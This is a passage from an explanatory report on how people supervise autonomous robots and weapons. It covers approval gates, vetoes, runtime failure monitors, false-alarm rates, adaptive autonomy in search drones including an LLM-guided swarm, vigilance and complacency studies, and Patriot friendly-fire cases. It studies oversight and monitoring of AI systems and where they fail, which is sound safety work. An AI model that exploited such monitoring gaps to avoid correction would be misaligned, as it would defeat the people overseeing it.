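The researchers tested the gate on a simulated arm with a moving base. In a setting that the robot shared with people, they requested medium- and high-risk actions with and without approval. The gate blocked 100% of the unapproved requests, and all of those requests went ahead when the researchers removed it. A computer generated the approvals at random and no person took part, so the experiment did not test human judgment. A perfect score would also be expected, because the gate only has to check whether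 an approval exists.

The software was worse at detecting problems after an action had begun. It detected 61.3% of the rule violations that the researchers introduced at that stage, but only 24.8% of those in which a person came too close. This second rate was low mainly because the software ignored people in settings where it did not predict any. This is a serious weakness, since an unexpected person is one of the best reasons to cancel an approval.

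### Approval compared with veto

None of these three teams compared approval with a veto, but researchers who study how one person controls several drones have. They call approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception".

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators supervise up to four simulated drones by manual control, approval or veto. Approval produced the highest performance scores, the most trust and the best ratings of situation awareness (a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next), according to a 2007 review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. The advantage may not be robust, however. Cummings and Mitchell reported in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff's group found no difference.

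Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment with 12 people, a mix of students, officer trainees and serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones that attacked air defences on a fixed schedule. The researchers assigned three people to each of four designs:

| Design | Help from the computer | Who arms and fires |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of the schedule | The operator |
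| Passive | A coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | A timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggested changes | The operator |
| Super-active | A timeline | The drone, unless the operator vetoes it; up to 30 seconds' notice |

Every participant completed a calm session with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13. Sometimes a chat message removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed it might let a drone destroy a target it no longer had permission to attack.

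This mistake happened once in the calm sessions and seven times in the busy ones. Each person had nominally two chances to make it in the calm session and three in the busy one, so the error rates were about 4% and 19%. People using the veto or manual designs made more of these mistakes than people using the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with three people per design.

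Mitchell concluded in a thesis on the experiment, *Mitigation of human supervisory control wait times through automation strategies*, that the veto design performed best on several measures but led drones to destroy friendly targets more often. When questioned, people using this design had the best grasp of what was happening. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that these people had nevertheless left the firing to the computer without checking it against the updated list, and advised against a veto where a wrong action would have severe consequences, as with weapons.

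The manual design suggests that an approval step has limited value as a safeguard. Its operators fired every shot themselves, but this did not help those who had missed the message, and the group destroyed the wrong targets about as often as the veto group.

Cummings and Mitchell consider the active design the closest to approval, and it had the worst scores in the busy session. But its suggestions were about the schedule. The warnings led people to keep asking for later attack times, and the extra requests overloaded them. The poor result is therefore little evidence about approving individual shots.

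Dunlap and colleagues (2006), whose work Cummings, Bruni and colleagues summarised, came closer to testing that. Operators accepted or rejected plans proposed by groups of four to eight armed drones, or suggested alternatives. The plans were usually correct, and the operators got used to accepting them automatically. As a result, the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets.

Cummings and Guerlain examined how a computer's proposal affects a person's choice. They gave 64 engineering students printed versions of their display and asked them to pick a missile to redirect to a new target. Each student did this once with only the data and once with symbols that ranked the possible missiles. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the algorithm could not take certain intelligence into account.

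The students decided faster with the ranking, but not more accurately overall. They gave significantly more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). The experiment compared a recommendation with no recommendation, so it does not show whether approval is better than a veto. The results led Cummings and Guerlain to leave the ranking out of the missile display but keep the automatic list of available missiles.

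The designer of an approval gate could do something similar by having the robot show the operator its photographs and ask what the boat is before revealing its own classification. Answering takes longer than pressing "approve", so this suits rare and serious decisions best.

Most of these studies are small or used students. Resnick Samotin (2026) ran a survey experiment on over-reliance on AI with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and wrote that evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI remains limited. The existing studies suggest that requiring approval gives weak protection when the supervisor is busy and used to approving requests.

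### The sentry gun on the Korean border

Outsiders can find it hard to learn whether a weapon has an approval gate. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun, for the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. The project began in 2003 and produced prototypes in 2006. The gun has cameras, a laser rangefinder and a machine gun, and can detect people up to 4 kilometres away by day and about 2 kilometres at night.

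The SGR-A1 sentry gun treats anyone in the zone as an enemy and asks for a spoken access code. If the person does not give the code, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a more powerful weapon. An operator can override the gun and talk to the person through its microphone and loudspeaker.

A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University reported that either a soldier could fire the gun or the robot could fire it in a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". But Samsung Techwin's spokesperson, Huh Kwang-hak, said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". The company should know its own product, but it also had a reason to avoid the label "killer robot". Both statements could be true if the gun existed in different versions, or if the army had switched the automatic mode off. The project is secret, and the number of guns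 on the border is unknown.

An inspector could not tell whether a gun needs human approval to fire just by watching it, because a gun waiting for approval looks the same as one whose software has ruled out firing. The inspector would need to see the software and its settings, or a log that matches each shot with an approval.

If the gun can fire without approval, its users have in effect approved in advance shooting anyone in the zone who fails to give the code. That could include a North Korean soldier trying to defect, who would not know the code. A South Korean soldier who had to approve each shot might see that the defector's hands were up.

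A person would often have time to approve an action before the robot takes it. An intruder running at 5 metres per second needs 100 seconds to cover 500 metres, far longer than a ship's crew has to stop an incoming missile. The main exception is an intruder who is already shooting.

### A person at the moment of firing

Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, defends human approval in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. Ramos accepts that weapons may be able to choose their own targets at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is little to confuse their sensors. But in close combat on the ground, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers work out people's intentions from context and behaviour, whereas software only compares images with statistical patterns, and that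 more data and computing power will not close this gap.

Soldiers also misidentify people, especially under stress, and Ramos gives an example. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts showed that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

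In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* partly blames a poor display that did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing. The crew had to work this out in their heads, on paper or with a calculator during combat.

These cases show that human approval is fallible, but not that software would do better. To find that out, researchers would have to give soldiers and software the same scenes and count the mistakes of each. Even if the software made fewer, accountability would still be an argument for human approval. After the shooting, Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

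Ramos would still use AI to inform the decision, and thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. A weapon could even require approval from both the soldier and the software before it fires. Suppose the soldier wrongly approves 10% of mistaken targets and the software fails to flag 20% of them. If their errors are independent, only 2% of mistaken targets get past both. If both rely on the same misleading evidence, the figure could be as high as 10%, the same as with the soldier alone. In 2009, the intercepts, the snipers' accounts and the machine-gun team's accounts were all consistent, so the software would have needed other evidence to find a contradiction, such as the positions of the other Rangers.

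## Monitoring the robot and noticing its errors

A supervisor approves only a few of a robot's actions. The robot takes the rest by itself, and the supervisor can veto or override one only after noticing that something is wrong. Software can help by showing what the robot is about to do and by raising an alarm when its behaviour looks abnormal. Both depend on the supervisor still paying attention, which is hard when the robot rarely fails.

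### What the supervisor needs to see

Live video of a delivery robot standing on the pavement does not explain why it has stopped. The robot may be letting a pedestrian pass, or it may have lost track of its position. The supervisor can tell the difference if the display also includes information from the robot's software:

| Information | Example | What the supervisor might notice |
|---|---|---|
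| State | Stopped; position known to within 5 metres | The robot does not know which side of the road it is on |
| Present goal | Deliver to 14 Mill Lane | The customer has changed the address |
| Next action | Cross at the corner | Roadworks have closed that crossing |
| Confidence | 70% sure that the road is clear | A parked van blocks the camera's view |
| Time left to intervene | 6 seconds until it enters the road | This robot needs attention before the others |

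Showing the robot's next action is especially useful because it lets the supervisor catch a mistake before the robot makes it. The video must stay on the screen too, because a robot that is wrong about its position will display the wrong position.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers. One of them, from a NASA standard, calls for projecting the robot's future state and showing how uncertain the projection is. For example, a battery reading of 40% is more useful if the display adds that the trip home will use between 30% and 45%, because the supervisor can then see that the robot might not make it.

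The same standard requires the robot to notify its operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode. Otherwise, the operator may believe the robot will wait for approval when it has already switched to acting alone.

Of the 361 requirements, 35 concern the visibility of the robot's status, but only three require a decision aid to alert the operator when it cannot help, for example because a problem is beyond its capability. The counts do not measure importance, but they suggest that standards focus more on what a machine is doing than on what it cannot do. A supervisor needs to know both, because a blank screen could mean that the robot has found no hazards or that it cannot recognise them.

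### Software that watches for trouble

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a robot's behaviour during the mission and raises an alarm if it looks wrong. The simplest monitors compare measurements with fixed limits, such as a top speed, a minimum battery charge or the edge of a permitted area.

The alarm has to come early enough for someone to respond. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area and needs 25 metres to stop. If the supervisor takes 8 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and send a stop command, the alarm must sound at least this far from the edge:

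15 × 8 + 25 = 145 metres

If the drone stops by itself, it can start braking 25 metres from the edge. It is therefore usually better for the robot to enforce simple limits and then inform the supervisor.

Fixed limits work only for problems that the designer foresaw. A robot arm can knock over a cup without exceeding any limit on speed or force. Researchers have therefore built monitors that check for unfamiliar camera images or inconsistent movements, which may signal that a robot is about to fail.

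Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested such monitors against a clock with no camera or other sensors, which raised an alarm once a robot had spent longer on a task than successful attempts normally take. They compared the clock with a monitor called FIPER on five tasks, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed attempts that set off an alarm and the share of successful attempts that did not. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5.

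The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On the PushT task, it scored 0.971, against 0.712 for FIPER. Both detected nearly all the failures, but FIPER raised an alarm in 56% of the successful attempts, compared with 6% for the clock.

The clock did well because a successful attempt ended as soon as the robot succeeded, while a failed one ran until time was up. On PushT, every failed attempt lasted the full 38 steps, so an alarm near the end could identify the failures almost perfectly, but by then it was nearly useless to a supervisor. When Li and colleagues used a score that rewards early alarms, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks. In a separate test with 816 new attempts by a different robot system, they raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965 by changing only the rule for when an attempt ends.

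FIPER's early warnings were weak too. A quarter of the way through the longest attempts, its balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data. In a further test on another system, Li and colleagues found that adding camera images to data on the robot's movements improved a monitor's chance of ranking a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one by only about a third of a percentage point.

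A buyer of such a monitor should therefore ask how long before the failure the alarm came, and whether a timer would have worked as well. A timer is also useful in itself, because a warehouse robot that has taken three times as long as usual to pick up a box probably needs help.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the robot rarely makes mistakes. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong, and the monitor flags 95% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. In 100,000 decisions, the robot makes 100 errors and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 right decisions, which is 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

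95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

In general, if p is the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that the monitor flags and a the share of right decisions that it flags, the share of real alarms is:

p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·a)

With these numbers, a supervisor has to check about 54 alarms to find one error. If each check takes 30 seconds, that is 27 minutes of work per error. A supervisor who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right 98% of the time, and their experience nearly every day will reinforce the belief that the alarms do not matter.

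FIPER's results on PushT would be much worse in practice. If a robot failed only once in 1,000 attempts and FIPER kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would raise about 570 alarms for each failure it detected.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation. Designers often cause this problem by setting an alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. A monitor that performs well in a test where half the attempts fail can frustrate operators in a warehouse where almost none fail, because most of its alarms there are false.

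The designer can set a stricter threshold, so that the monitor needs stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. The table gives invented but plausible results for 100,000 decisions:

| Threshold | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | about 500 | 14% |
| Strict | 60 | 40 | about 50 | 55% |

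The medium threshold requires about 4,500 fewer checks than the loose one but misses 15 more errors. If a check costs one dollar, the loose threshold costs about $300 for each additional error it finds, which is a low price if the error could injure someone.

This comparison assumes that the supervisor checks every alarm. Suppose the supervisor has become so tired of false alarms that they properly check only 40% of the alarms from the loose monitor. They would then find 38 errors. If they checked 90% of the alarms from the medium monitor, they would find 72, even though that monitor is less sensitive.

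A designer can also raise the share of real alarms by using the monitor mainly where errors are common. If a delivery robot makes 1 wrong decision in 50 when it is snowing, 28% of the loose monitor's alarms will be real. The designer could use the loose threshold in snow and a stricter one on clear days.

### Robots that lower their own autonomy

A robot can also respond to signs of trouble by asking for permission more often. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for drones that search for people in rivers. The drones normally act by themselves while a person watches. When a drone's vision becomes unreliable, it temporarily needs approval for some decisions.

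The researchers, at the University of Notre Dame in the United States, pointed to the death of a woman hit in March 2018 by one of Uber's self-driving test cars, which had a human backup driver. The car's software detected the woman six seconds before the crash and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. It did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking in these circumstances and had not designed the system to alert the driver. An alert at 1.3 seconds would probably have come too late, but the changing labels were an earlier sign that the software was failing to identify her.

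Abraham and colleagues wanted the drone to estimate how reliable its vision was in two ways. First, the software analyses an image several times, each time with a different random part of the vision model switched off. If the results vary widely, the model is uncertain. The software also compares the current weather, light and terrain with those in the model's training images, because a model trained on few snowy scenes may be wrong in snow even when its confidence is high.

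The drone then follows three rules. If its confidence that it has found a person is above a threshold and its vision is reliable, it starts tracking the person and informs the supervisor. If its confidence is above the threshold but its vision is unreliable, it sends an urgent request for permission to start tracking. If its confidence is somewhat below the threshold, it sends a low-priority alert and continues its task. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.4 and the drone's confidence is 0.43. It would normally start tracking, but because snow is rare in its training images, it asks for permission first. The supervisor can agree, reject the sighting or ask for more pictures.

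Small fluctuations in uncertainty could make such a drone switch back and forth between asking and acting. To prevent this, the designers included a hysteresis band, with one limit for lowering autonomy and another for restoring it. For example, the drone might start asking for permission when its uncertainty rises above 0.7 and stop only when it falls below 0.5. If the readings were 0.69, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71, the drone would change its behaviour once, rather than the three times it would with a single limit at 0.7.

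Under the proposal, when several drones need help at once, the most urgent requests go to the supervisor and the other drones use their best judgement until the supervisor can review their decisions. This is a weakness in a snowstorm, which affects every drone in the area, because some drones would regain their autonomy just when their vision was worst. It would be safer for a drone that cannot get an answer to keep searching or circle near the possible victim, since neither action depends on the sighting being right.

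Abraham and colleagues built only parts of the system and left experiments with the thresholds for later. Two of them also worked on a successor, CAIRN, which Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*. CAIRN uses a large language model to work out what an object means for a search. For example, a red hat floating in a lake matters if the missing child was wearing one.

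The language model can be inconsistent. The researchers asked twice whether a blue and black bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist with a red one, and received opposite answers. CAIRN therefore limits what the drones can do with the model's conclusions. It assigns a probability to each of five search strategies and measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, using a quantity called entropy:

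H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that strategy i is the best one. The researchers gave two examples:

| Strategy | One strategy dominates | No strategy dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Search the region around the last known position | 65% | 23% |
| Search the waterways | 12% | 22% |
| Search the trails | 10% | 22% |
| Search the shelters | 8% | 21% |
| Follow the contours of the land | 5% | 12% |
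| Entropy (the maximum is 2.32) | 1.61 | 2.29 |

When one strategy dominates, a drone can follow it without permission but needs permission to switch to another. When none dominates, the drone can switch among the leading strategies as long as it notifies the operator. In the second example, it would need permission only for the contour search.

The drones have more freedom when they are less certain. This rule makes sense if the strategies are about equally good, because switching between them then risks little. It is less suitable if the probabilities are close because the drones have misunderstood the clues. In the 2021 design, by contrast, doubt about what the camera shows always leads to a question.

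New clues change the probabilities gradually. In CAIRN's formula, strong evidence for a strategy multiplies its probability by 1.8, and the software rescales all five probabilities to total 100%. In the first example, a red hat in a lake would raise the waterways search from 12% to about 20% and lower the region search from 65% to 59%. The region search would still dominate, so a person would have to approve the change of plan.

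A drone can make a short detour on its own, such as two minutes to look at a red object in a tree, but must refer a long one to a person. Fixed limits on altitude, distance, location and battery charge apply whatever the language model recommends.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation with seven types of lost person, 20 clues and three locations. In one search, seven simulated drones found a girl by a lake after an operator approved moving the search to the waterways. The researchers reported that the system behaved as expected, but did not report how often it misjudged a clue or how often operators approved a bad plan. The system may also be too slow for some searches. Each step that used the language model took 30 to 45 seconds, and a clue went through five reasoning steps, which took about 2.5 to 4 minutes. That delay may be acceptable on land, but a person drifting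 down a river at one metre per second would travel 150 to 225 metres in that time.

The operator can also decide in advance how cautious the drones should be. In the simulated searches in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), one operator supervises several drones and sets two confidence thresholds for each part of the search area, based on that part's difficulty. The operator then receives each suspected target with a confidence value and decides whether to approve the target.

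All these designs rely on the robot having some sign that it might be wrong. It will not ask for help with a hazard it never reports. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), an AI model given one task can leave out dangers it could otherwise report. A drone looking for a red jacket might not mention a fallen power line, and a supervisor who trusts the drone is unlikely to look for one.

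### How attention fades

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He asked people to watch a simulated radar display for two hours and report rare signals. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In some demanding tasks it begins within five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*. People also respond more slowly as a watch goes on.

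Some of the classic experiments presented about 30 signals an hour. A robot that makes one decision a minute and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes an error about every 17 hours, so its supervisor might work for two days without seeing one. Laboratory experiments rarely last long enough to measure how well people watch for something that rare.

Reliable automation also creates a problem called complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to detect any it missed. The system's reliability stayed either high or low for some people and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

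After about 20 minutes, the people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability changed. Having other work to do therefore seems to be an important cause of complacency, at least in sessions this short. A robot supervisor who also answers customers' messages or watches other robots is at greater risk of missing failures.

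People who rely on an automatic aid may miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or follow its bad advice despite evidence against it. The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target, pressed buttons when they passed points on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments were always right.

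The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong advice on another six:

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number missed of the six unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Average number of times people followed wrong advice, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Average number of correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

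The aid improved the overall score but made people much worse at dealing with its failures. Of the people who had the aid, only one never followed its wrong advice, and 23% followed it all six times. Aviation Today (2000) took the results as a warning about cockpit automation. Whether the results justify doing without an aid depends on which events matter most. For a supervisor whose main job is to catch the robot's rare dangerous errors, the first two rows of the table matter more than the third.

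The students underestimated the aid's overall reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was right 94% of the time. They still followed it when the gauges and map contradicted it. Reminding supervisors that a robot makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

A person who has been passively watching a machine may also struggle to work out what is happening after it fails. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes decisions using rules supplied by specialists. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

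### A recent experiment with an AI agent

Many of the older experiments used simple gauges and students. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice the errors of a modern AI agent. The agent wrote code and did not control a robot, but its supervisors, like a robot's, had to judge work they had not done themselves.

Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent error, which the checks did not detect. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

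People found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed an error, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot's work is safe.

Time on task was a better guide to whether people had fixed the silent error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time the fix took. When they fixed the error, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. These supervisors could take as long as they liked, while a robot's supervisor may have only a few seconds.

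Participants who were more skilled in Python also fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds for robots, a company would do better to hire supervisors who know the warehouse or the streets than people with experience of robots.

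### What helps supervisors notice errors

One remedy is to insert faults on purpose to keep supervisors alert, but Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is short-lived. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, people fixed 40% of silent errors after an obvious failure and 39% before one. A robot makes hundreds of correct decisions between errors, so the effect of an occasional inserted fault would probably wear off long before the next real one.

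Deliberately inserted faults are useful for measuring how well a supervisor performs. If a supervisor catches 70 of 100 inserted faults, the true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 80%. Collecting 100 real errors from a robot that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions would take about 100,000 decisions. The owner could use the measured rate to decide whether an approval gate is worthwhile. However, the inserted faults have to resemble real ones, and the software must prevent the robot from acting on them. Supervisors may also start to mistake real emergencies for tests.

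Telling people about their mistakes may help more. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group that didn't receive the results. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so they seem to have become better at checking but not at judging whether they had checked enough.

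Periods of manual work address the passivity that Endsley and Kiris described, and can also help people keep their skills. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while they lose the skill to do it. A warehouse supervisor could drive a robot by hand for ten minutes each hour to stay familiar with how it moves. The students in Skitka's experiment who worked without an aid missed almost none of the six critical events but did worse overall, so manual work should take place where a person's mistakes do little harm.

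Ordinary breaks are easier to arrange. *The vigilance decrement* describes an early experiment in which people's responses slowed during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption at 40 minutes. In the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, people monitored better when the automation's reliability varied. Making a robot less reliable to keep its supervisor alert would be impractical, but an owner could rotate supervisors among robots or areas that cause different amounts of trouble.

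A display of uncertainty can direct attention to the decisions most likely to be wrong. It should describe the particular decision, because Skitka's students knew their aid was imperfect in general and still followed its bad advice. But the robot may be least certain in situations that a person also finds hard. The ship-navigation experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* reflected this by making the automated advice wrong more often on difficult problems. A supervisor looking at a blurred shape in the snow may be unable to improve on the robot's guess without a second picture from another angle.

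Early warnings give the supervisor time to recover situation awareness before having to act. A US Federal Aviation Administration requirement in Mavridou and colleagues' collection is that a warning of a coming failure should allow for the time the user needs to adjust. If a supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand a scene, a warning 5 seconds ahead is too late for a good decision, and the robot should enter a safe state first. Warnings are most dependable for events that software can predict well, such as a battery running down or a robot approaching the edge of its map. Li and colleagues' tests give little reason to expect monitors that predict failures from camera images to be as dependable.

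Software could also monitor the supervisor and raise an alarm when attention drifts. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) links disengagement and reduced vigilance to different eye movements during a supervisory task. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, heart activity and breathing but found no reliable sign that someone was about to miss an error. People who fixed silent errors moved their eyes less on average, but the researchers did not find this pattern when they compared the same person's successes and failures. An alarm based on such weak signals would often go off when supervisors were paying attention, and they would soon learn to ignore it too.

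## Vetoing an action in the time available

A supervisor can notice a robot's mistake and still be too late to stop it. This is a particular danger when the supervisor can only veto actions, because the robot carries on unless someone objects.

The time available for a veto starts when the robot announces the action and can end before any harm occurs. A delivery robot can brake halfway across a road, but it would then be standing in traffic, so the supervisor should veto the crossing while the robot is still at the kerb.

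### The time budget

Five steps have to fit into the window. Suppose a delivery robot announces that it will start to cross a road in 10 seconds. The times might be:

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Alert: the supervisor notices the announcement | 3 seconds |
| Understanding: the supervisor looks at the video and works out what is happening | 3 seconds |
| Decision: the supervisor chooses to stop the robot and presses the button | 1 second |
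| Transmission: the command reaches the robot | 0.5 seconds |
| Shutdown: the robot cancels the action | 0.5 seconds |
| Total | 8 seconds |

On average, the supervisor has 2 seconds to spare. But people sometimes take much longer than average to notice something. Suppose the chance of taking longer than t seconds to notice the announcement is e^(−t/3), and the other four steps always take 5 seconds. The supervisor then must notice within 5 seconds and will fail to do so 19% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, the designer would need a window of about 19 seconds.

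A delivery robot can usually wait that long. An air-defence weapon often cannot, because the incoming missile sets the deadline.

### An incoming missile

Suppose a radar detects a missile 20 km away, flying straight towards it at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in about 67 seconds. The software needs 15 seconds to classify it, and the interceptor has to leave 25 seconds before the missile arrives. The time left for a person is:

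20,000 / 300 − 15 − 25 ≈ 27 seconds

In general, if R is the distance at which the radar detects the threat, v its speed, c the classification time and ℓ the time before arrival at which the interceptor must leave, the veto window is:

W = R/v − c − ℓ

The window shrinks quickly as the distance falls:

| Distance at detection | Time until arrival | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 67 seconds | 27 seconds |
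| 15 km | 50 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 12 km | 40 seconds | None |
| 10 km | 33 seconds | None; the software itself is 7 seconds late |

A missile flying twice as fast would leave no time even if the radar detected it at 20 km. If five of the slower missiles arrived together, the operator would have an average of about 5 seconds for each.

The operator gets the full 27 seconds only if the weapon waits until the last moment to fire. If it fires as soon as it has classified the target, the operator has no time to veto the launch. Some weapons let the operator stop an interceptor in flight, which adds a few seconds.

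### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot operators can prevent a shot in both the semi-automatic mode, which requires their approval for each shot, and the automatic mode, which gives them only a veto. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traced how the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

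Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a US system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to mistake for one another. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

During the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched to automatic mode to shoot at Iraqi ballistic missiles, because interception was too complex and fast for a person to control each step. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers of automated air defence and urged caution, without success.

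### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol appeared on their display for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it was coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide. Their means of checking were poor:

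| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Symbol on the display | An anti-radiation missile |
| Encrypted identification signal | No reply; the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power |
| Unencrypted identification signal | Not possible; the battery had not loaded the codes |
| Wider picture of the airspace | Limited; the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages through another battery |
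| Waiting for the target's path to change | The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado, but the crew fired first |

The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry concluded that much narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, would have been better. It also criticised the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms.

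The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry described the crew as launching the missile, while Hawley blamed reliance on the automatic mode for both of the war's Patriot shootdowns, so it is unclear whether the crew approved this shot or merely failed to veto it. Either way, almost all their evidence came from the system they were supposed to check.

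### The Navy F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which in effect added an approval gate because the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to their aircraft carrier, when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A second battery made the same mistake. The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024), which recounts the earlier incident, says the two batteries' reports together strengthened the operators' belief that the threat was real.

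But the reports were probably not independent, so a second Patriot radar was a poor check on the first. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software's role in military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track.

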